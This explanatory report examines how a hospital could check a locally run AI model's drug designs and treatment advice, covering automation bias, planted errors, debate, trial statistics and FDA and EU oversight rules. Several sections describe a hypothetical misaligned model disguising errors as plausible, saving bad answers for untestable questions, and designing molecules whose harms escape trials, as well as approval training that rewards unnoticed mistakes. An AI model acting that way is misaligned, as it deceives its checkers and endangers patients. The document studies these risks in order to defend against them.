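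Reviewers at this company seem to have given less attention to all changes, not only to AI's work. When He and colleagues compared similar changes by the same author in the same month, those with an AI label drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first review to the merge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger set of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of change, even though people still reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use. In open-source projects, where nobody has to review changes, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged changes that a person had made with AI received no outside review or comment.

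The printer and locked room limit how much model output the hospital has to check, which is an unplanned benefit of the air gap. A chemist who gets one page a week can spend a day checking it. If the group comes to like the model and asks for ten pages a week, she will have to spend less time on each, and nobody will be able to tell that from the number of signed pages.

### Errors made to look right

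Suppose the model prints 1,000 answers and 5% of them are wrong. The chemist catches 80% of the wrong answers and rejects 10% of the good ones. She is a good checker when the errors are accidental. Now suppose the same number of answers are wrong, but the errors look right and she catches only 20% of them.

| | Honest mistakes | Errors made to look right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 50 |
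| Wrong answers she catches | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong answers she accepts | 10 | 40 |
| Good answers she accepts | 855 | 855 |
| All accepted answers | 865 | 895 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 4.5% |

In general, if w is the share of answers that are wrong, c the share of wrong answers she catches, and r the share of good answers she rejects, then

share of accepted answers that are wrong = w(1 − c) ÷ [w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − r)]

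In the first column, her checking cuts the share of wrong answers to less than a quarter of what it was. In the second, the share falls only from 5% to 4.5%, and the hospital still loses 95 good answers. If she caught just 10% of the errors, the same as the share of good answers she rejects, 45 wrong answers would remain among 900. That is still 5%, which is what the hospital could expect if it discarded a tenth of the answers at random.

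The 80% doesn't apply to a misaligned model because it is an average over accidental mistakes. Some of these are glaring, such as a carbon atom with five bonds or a dose a thousand times too high, and they raise the average. A misaligned model trying to get a harmful molecule accepted would avoid them and choose a molecule that the chemist was unlikely to question. All its errors would be of the kind she is worst at catching, and her record with accidental mistakes is poor evidence of how often she would catch those. The model could also save its bad answers for questions nobody can test soon, so the 5% might not hold either. Even a model with no harmful aim can produce errors that look right if developers train it on people's approval, because this rewards the mistakes people don't notice.

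The trials with doctors fall between the two columns. Researchers chose the errors deliberately, but in Pakistan they chose ones that a trained doctor should be able to find. A deceptive model has no reason to do that, so the 73.3% score is not a worst case. The 20% in the table is only an illustration. Measuring a real figure would require testing expert chemists against a capable model that was trying to fool them, and the result would apply only to that model and those chemists.

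### What helps the checker

The easiest remedy is for checkers to record their own judgement before they see the model's. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes ten trainee radiologists who read 112 mammography examinations alone and then again with AI. They changed 9.7% of their ratings. Their sensitivity, the share of suspicious breasts they flagged, rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, measured against an expert panel's opinion rather than confirmed cancers. So people who record their judgement first can still benefit from AI. But no comparison group saw the AI's output from the start, and the researchers didn't add deliberate errors to that output, so the study can't show that judging first protects people from the model's mistakes.

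A study of rare blood diseases is more discouraging. Physicians gave a diagnosis, then a second after seeing a model's answer and a third after seeing its reasoning. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that when the model's response was biased, the second diagnosis often stayed the same or got worse, and that seeing the reasoning didn't help. The estimate is extremely imprecise, and physicians are sometimes right to keep their answer after bad advice. I would still have a chemist write down her own answer before reading the model's, because it takes only a few minutes and leaves a record of how often the model's output changes her mind. If she is asking for a new molecule and has no answer to write down, she can list what would make her reject one.

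Asking the model for more explanation, the first remedy people think of, has little support. According to the medical education review, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong answers, which is consistent with the results for the students and laypeople above.

Planted errors have a better rationale. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for objects in cluttered images. The participants missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airport security systems insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images partly for this reason. The hospital's operator could add pages with a known flaw to those the chemist checks, and tell her afterwards which ones they were. This would keep her alert and also measure how often she catches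 errors. If she catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 56% and 94%. The rate is only as informative as the errors are realistic, so someone skilled has to write them, perhaps with a second model's help. The operator also has to make sure that no planted page leaves the room.

How much a second checker helps depends on whether the two miss the same errors. Suppose each catches 80% of wrong answers, and their misses are independent. Together they miss 4%, so if the hospital uses only the answers both accept, two of the 50 wrong ones get through. They also reject about 180 good answers between them, compared with 95 for one checker. If instead both catch the same 40 errors and miss the same ten, the second checker finds no new errors but still rejects more good answers. That leaves ten wrong answers among about 780 accepted, or 1.3%, which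 is slightly worse than with one checker. The hospital's two checkers have different training, which makes their mistakes less alike, but it also means that the physician can't really replace the chemist in judging whether a synthesis will work. They should write down their verdicts separately before they talk.

The second reader could be another model. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 randomised trial of this. The trial gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, both based on the average rating from three models from different families. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (plausible range 1.4 to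 13.9). This is the most direct evidence for any of these remedies, although the trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

The test also favoured the three models, because the experimenters had put the errors in and there was no particular reason to expect another model to accept them. A second model is much more likely to share an error that the first one made itself. The cause may be flawed papers that both were trained on, but it can also be that one was trained on the other's output, that both read the same wrong laboratory file in the locked room, that the second is a copy of the first, or that it was given the first model's argument before it produced its own answer. The hospital should therefore pick a model from another developer and give it the question and the raw data without the answer, though this won't correct a mistake in papers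 that both developers used.

The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human experts. But these reviewers listed the serious faults among many trivial ones, and the agents' own review process mostly returned "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight. Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the stricter AI reviewers could tell good work from bad or would have rejected every paper.

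Developers can also train a model to give answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried this with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a small model, the verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct, and a larger model, the prover, to play two roles. The helpful prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, and the cycle repeated. As training went on, people working under time pressure judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, but the sneaky prover's less accurately.

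The second half of that result shows that people got worse at checking when a model learned to make errors look right, which is an experimental version of the table's second column. The method is attractive for the hospital only if the model it downloads has learned the helpful role, and a checker can't tell this from a clear and pleasant page. The method also needs training questions with known answers, and there are plenty of these in grade-school maths but almost none for new drugs for a rare disease.

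In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Debate should help the person find the right answer if pointing out a lie is easier than defending one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about texts that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without the debaters' help. The debaters could quote the text, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so they had some evidence they could trust.

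The hospital could run a debate inside the locked room between two models on separate computers, one arguing for the molecule and the other against it. The debate would work best on points the chemist can look up, such as whether a paper in the library brought into the room reports that a similar compound is safe. It would help less when the deciding fact isn't in the library. If the molecule slowly damages the liver but neither model has that information, neither will bring it up, and the chemist will judge a debate that leaves out the damage.

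## How would a printed medical answer be tested before it reaches patients?

Even after the chemist and the physician have both signed the page with the new molecule, the hospital can't give the molecule to a patient until it has passed laboratory, animal and human tests. The hospital might also ask the model how to treat one particular patient. That answer can't go through the same tests, and a physician may have only minutes to check it.

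### From the page to the pharmacy

Each stage of drug testing has a different purpose. The trial sizes below are US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures, as reported in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Stage | Question | Errors it catches | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Can chemists make the molecule, and does it match the page? | Unstable structures, faulty recipes | Any effect on living things |
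| Cell assays | Does it block the enzyme without killing cells? | Molecules that worked only in a computer, crude poisons | Effects that need a whole body, such as what the liver turns it into |
| Animal studies | Does it reach the right organ, and what dose does damage? | Poor absorption, severe organ damage | Harms specific to people |
| Phase 1 (20 to 100 people) | What dose can people tolerate? | Common side effects that appear quickly | Whether it helps, and harms that only sick people suffer |
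| Phase 2 (up to several hundred patients) | Does it seem to work? | Drugs aimed at the wrong target, frequent side effects | Rare harms, and benefits that are only luck |
| Phase 3 (300 to 3,000 patients) | Does it work better than the alternative? | Lucky phase 2 results, less common harms | Harms that are very rare, start late or affect patients the trial left out |
| Monitoring after approval | What happens in ordinary use? | Rare and late harms that doctors recognise and report | Harms that look like the disease or like ageing |

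Synthesis and cell assays are cheap enough to try on many of the model's ideas. Insilico Medicine, an AI drug design company, says that each of its projects from 2021 to 2024 had to make and test about 60 to 200 molecules, which it presents as a small number. If a hospital prints and tests only one molecule, that molecule will probably fail.

AI-designed antibiotics can fail before anyone tests them, because chemists may be unable to make them. In *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues (2025) used generative models to propose millions of compounds against gonorrhoea and drug-resistant staph infections. They picked 80 candidates for gonorrhoea, but chemical suppliers could make only two. Across both infections they tested 24 new compounds, and seven killed bacteria selectively. The two best reduced infections in mice. People chose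 the bacteria, the filters for toxic structures and the compounds to make. These experiments can't show whether either compound is safe or effective in people.

Human trials reject most of the remaining candidates. According to the tracker, about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25% to 30% from phase 3, which gives an overall success rate of 6% or 7%. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* gives a higher figure, with regulators approving about 12% of candidates. Experts thought all these drugs were good enough to give to people, and most of them failed, so the two signatures on the hospital's page are weak evidence that the molecule will work.

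### Rentosertib

The best-documented drug designed with AI is rentosertib, Insilico's pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. Half of IPF patients die within about three to four years. Insilico's software identified the protein TNIK as a target and designed a molecule to block it. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the team went from finding the target to naming a drug candidate in about 18 months. Animal studies and a phase 1 trial with 78 healthy participants supported the drug.

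People did much of the work. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the software generated its molecules to fit the known structure of part of TNIK. Chemists made the molecules, other researchers tested them in cells and animals, and doctors ran the trials.

The phase 2a trial, published in June 2025, enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting what. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports the adverse events, which are any medical problems during treatment, whatever their cause.

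| Group | Patients | Share with any adverse event | Patients with a serious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 70.6% | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 72.2% | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 83.3% | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 83.3% | 7 |

The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the top dose (plausible range 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 on placebo (plausible range from a fall of 116.1 to a rise of 75.6). The difference is about 119 millilitres, but a rough calculation from the two ranges gives a range from slightly below zero to about 250, so the drug may help a lot or not at all. Insilico says the benefit grew with the dose, which counts in the drug's favour. Zuojun Xu, who led the trial, said the groups were small and larger studies would have to confirm the findings.

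The safety results are less reassuring than the summaries suggest. Insilico calls serious adverse events "rare", and *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the hospital that led the trial, reports no serious safety issues. But by AJMC's count, 13 of the 54 patients on the drug had a serious event, including seven of the 18 on the top dose. IPF patients are very ill, so some would have had serious events anyway, and chance could easily explain the higher number on the top dose. Still, liver toxicity was one of the most common reasons for stopping treatment, though Insilico says all the adverse events resolved once patients stopped. The trial lasted only 12 weeks, so it couldn't have revealed liver damage that appears after eight months, as it does with the hospital's imagined molecule.

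A phase 3 trial could reveal whether a drug works. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received rentosertib in a phase 3 trial that compares it with placebo over 52 weeks. The trial will include 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites, and the registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

### Other AI-assisted drugs

Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease plaque psoriasis, is closer to approval. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, and Takeda, which is developing it, expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) describes two phase 3 trials, with 693 and 1,108 patients. After 16 weeks, 71.4% and 69.2% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 10.7% and 12.6% on placebo and 32.1% and 29.7% on apremilast, an older drug. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) describes a newer trial,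 with 604 patients, that compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, an approved drug that blocks the same protein. Skin cleared completely in 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib and 13.9% of those on deucravacitinib. These are strong results, although Takeda helped pay for all three trials.

AI's share of the credit for zasocitinib is debatable. According to the tracker, Nimbus combined physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against an already known target protein. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, says "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". The trials are therefore good evidence for computer-assisted chemistry, but weaker evidence for a model that prints a molecule in reply to a question.

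No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval by October 2026, and several have failed. One was Verge Genomics' AI-identified candidate for the nerve disease ALS, which didn't get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

Overall success rates are hard to interpret. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis in which 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase 1, well above the industry average. In phase 2, 40% succeeded, which was no better than usual according to the analysis. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a phase 2 figure of 45% for companies built around AI, compared with 29% for the industry. The two figures for AI are close, so the disagreement is mostly about how often ordinary drugs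 succeed. Both figures are also based on few drugs. Ren Feng, Insilico's co-CEO, who has a commercial interest in claiming otherwise, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs had not yet shown a higher clinical success rate.

If the pattern holds, AI is good at designing molecules that people can tolerate, but it hasn't yet been shown to choose the right targets for them. The hospital has already chosen its target, the enzyme behind the disease. Even if the model designs an excellent blocker, the patients might not improve, because blocking the enzyme doesn't help once the damage is done.

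### The rule of three

Even if nobody in a trial suffers a particular harm, the drug may still cause it. The rule of three gives the highest plausible rate of that harm, given that result.

Suppose the drug causes liver failure in a fraction p of the people who take it. The chance that one patient escapes is 1 − p, and the chance that n patients all escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, p is too high to be plausible if this chance is below 5%. The limit is therefore where

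(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Patients who took the drug, none with liver failure | Highest plausible rate | Cases if 100,000 people then take it |
|---|---|---|
| 54 (as many as took rentosertib in phase 2a) | 5.6% | Up to 5,600 |
| 300 | 1% | Up to 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 100 |

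Only patients who took the drug count towards n. If half of the 320 patients in rentosertib's phase 3 trial get the drug, the limit will be about 1.9% for any harm that none of them suffers. Takeda reports zasocitinib results from nearly 3,000 patients, but some of them took a placebo or another drug, so the limit for zasocitinib is probably somewhat above 0.1%.

The hospital is in a worse position because the disease is rare. If it can find only 40 patients to take the molecule and none are harmed, the true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as 7.5%. The country may not have enough patients for a larger trial.

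The rule also assumes that doctors would recognise a single case as the drug's fault, but many harms are illnesses that are also common without the drug. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack during the trial anyway, and the drug raises this to 1.2%. With 1,500 patients in each group, doctors would expect 15 heart attacks without the drug and 18 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If 100,000 people later took the drug for the same length of time, it would cause 200 extra heart attacks.

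Even a large trial can miss delayed harms if it ends too soon. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 2004, five years after its approval. A long trial had found more heart attacks and strokes among people who had taken it for over 18 months.

A trial can miss harms to a subgroup because it includes too few people in that group. If one patient in ten carries a gene that makes the drug dangerous, a trial with 300 treated patients includes about 30 carriers. Even if none of them is harmed, a harm rate of 10% among carriers remains plausible. Trials also often leave out pregnant women and people with several illnesses, who may take the drug once it is on sale.

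All of this applies equally to a drug designed by a human chemist, because the formula includes the number of patients and nothing about who designed the molecule. Regulators also largely disregard the source. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) notes that the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug development leaves out AI used in early discovery and covers only uses that affect regulatory decisions. This is sensible as long as a drug's designer has no influence over which harms the tests miss.

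### A designer that wants to pass the tests

A misaligned model might try to influence readers in this way, but the rule of three would still hold for a molecule it designed, because persuasive writing can't change whether the molecule causes liver failure. If 3,000 patients take it for a year and none has liver failure, the one-year rate of liver failure in similar patients is probably below 0.1%.

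A clean trial is much weaker evidence about patients and periods outside the trial when the drug comes from a hostile designer. An ordinary drug's side effects don't tend to begin just after a trial ends, so a clean first year is some reassurance about the second. A designer that wanted a harmful drug to pass would look for damage that starts after 52 weeks, affects only people the trial excludes, or appears only in combination with another common medicine. Adding patients of the same kind would do little to reveal such damage. Following patients for longer or enrolling a wider range of them would help more.

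Such a designer would need to know human biology far better than anyone does now. Michael Levitt, who shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, told an audience in Shanghai that good computer models exist for atoms and proteins, "but we don't have good computer models for patients". AI-designed drugs have so far often failed in phase 2 trials, which supports his view, because a system that could predict harm in people well enough to hide it from a trial could presumably also predict which drugs would work.

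Causing harm is easier than curing a disease, though. Toxicologists know of many substances that cause cancer years after exposure, and a model could propose a compound that does the same. Laboratories already test for the known mechanisms, for example by checking whether a compound damages DNA, so the compound would have to act through a mechanism that the standard tests miss. This seems unlikely with current models, but the risk will grow if models become much better at biology.

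A milder version of the problem can arise without any hostile aim. Insilico Medicine uses software to predict and improve the results of its clinical trials (*Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026). This is reasonable, since a drug that does well in a good trial is usually a good drug. But ranking thousands of molecules by their predicted trial results will favour some whose harms the trial can't detect, just as the docking program favours large molecules.

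The hospital's best precaution is to keep the model out of designing the tests. The model may suggest a dose, but people should decide the dose, how long the trial lasts, which patients to exclude and how to analyze the results, preferably before they read the model's recommendations. They should also test for harms that the printed argument doesn't mention.

### Advice about one patient

Suppose a patient with the rare disease develops a new symptom, and the physician asks the model which existing medicine to try. Trials have tested each medicine, but not the recommendation for this patient. If the patient recovers, nobody will know whether another medicine would have worked better. The only check before treatment is the physician's review of the page, and automation bias makes that review less reliable than it looks.

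US law has a test for software of this kind. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which explains the test, is guidance and so isn't binding. Software that helps a clinician decide about a patient escapes regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's record, test results or clinical guidelines.
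3. It gives a health professional recommendations, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails one of these criteria is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device and may require evidence before anyone sells it. The first criterion matters for an inherited disease because the FDA counts a genetic sequence as a pattern. A model that reads the patient's file of gene variants would therefore be a device, but one that reads a single established result in the record, such as whether the patient carries a known mutation, might not be.

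Under the third criterion, the FDA wants the software to offer options rather than a single directive. But it won't enforce its device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the clinician be able to see:

- what the software is for, and which patients and professionals it is meant for;
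- what information about the patient it used, and what was missing or unexpected;
- how it reaches its recommendations, in plain language;
- what data its developers relied on, and how well it did in clinical studies;
- which guidelines or studies support the recommendation, with their date or version.

One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It still fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician can't see which facts from the record it used, whether the developers tested it on separate data, or which factors influenced the result. A list of treatments for depression also fails, because the clinician can't get the full reports of the studies behind it.

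A language model in a locked room would have trouble meeting this list. The reasons it prints may not be what produced its answer. The developer of a downloaded model may not have said what was in its training data, and may never have tested it on patients with the rare disease. The FDA also recommends that software give users a way to get current information, for example by linking to a trusted source of drug labels. A printed page can't provide a live link, but it can give the name and date of each guideline so that the physician can look for a newer version on an ordinary computer.

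Urgent advice fails the fourth criterion because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review it. For this reason, a program that warns of sepsis is a device, and so is one that predicts a heart attack or stroke within 24 hours. The FDA sets no minimum number of minutes, and National Law Review comments that "time-critical" could cover many health care contexts.

This approach is weak because it only requires that the clinician be able to review the basis for a recommendation. A physician with fifteen minutes per patient may have access to the full report of every study and read none of them. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test whether their software is usable, but it doesn't require them to measure how many wrong recommendations clinicians catch. According to *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, the FDA's January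 2026 changes also allow companies to sell more software products without prior review.

The European Union makes human oversight a duty. Article 14 of its AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person in charge must be able to:

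- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or ignore or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

In the hospital's room, the last two are easy because the model can't act on its own and anyone can switch it off. The first three depend on the physician's knowledge and attention, which a developer can support but not guarantee.

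These duties don't apply yet. National Law Review reports that an amendment postponing them entered into force on 27 July 2026. CMS, a law firm, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The second date is the relevant one for most software that advises on treatment, and FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists it as a one-year delay. Until then, European law on medical devices still applies, but a hospital that wants Article 14's safeguards has to adopt them voluntarily.

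For advice on one patient, the hospital could ask the model only for options that guidelines already include. The worst answer would then be an ordinary treatment that suits this patient badly. If the model suggests something outside the guidelines, the physician should treat it as a research idea and take it to colleagues. That will take days, and some patients can't wait that long.

### The time that testing takes

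Drug testing also takes time that patients may not have. Insilico says it takes 12 to 18 months on average to go from starting a project to having a candidate ready for preclinical testing, compared with a typical two and a half to four years. That saves one to three years in a process that Bilodeau says can take up to 15 years. Speeding up the design further would save little more, because faster design doesn't shorten a 52-week trial.

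Xu expects rentosertib to be approved three to four years after phase 3 starts, if all goes well. That is about the median survival with IPF, so if the drug works, perhaps half of the patients diagnosed when the trial starts will die before they can get it. If it doesn't work, or if the seven serious events on the top dose were a sign that it is harmful, the same wait will protect many more people from taking it.

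Some companies hope to shorten the wait with simulated trials, which can take a month or less. KSL reports that one of them, BioinvestGPT, gave Reuters its predictions for several major trials in advance and got five of the first six right. The miss was a heart drug that the simulation predicted would work but that failed in patients. With only six trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. Simulations like these may help the hospital decide which molecule to test first, but they are too unreliable to replace a trial.

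How much testing is enough also depends on the patient. Somebody with IPF and two years to live may reasonably take a drug whose risk of liver failure could still be as high as 5%, while somebody with psoriasis probably shouldn't. The hospital's patients may be closer to the IPF patient if their disease is severe and has no treatment. They can decide whether to take that risk only if the physician tells them how few people have taken the molecule, and for how long.
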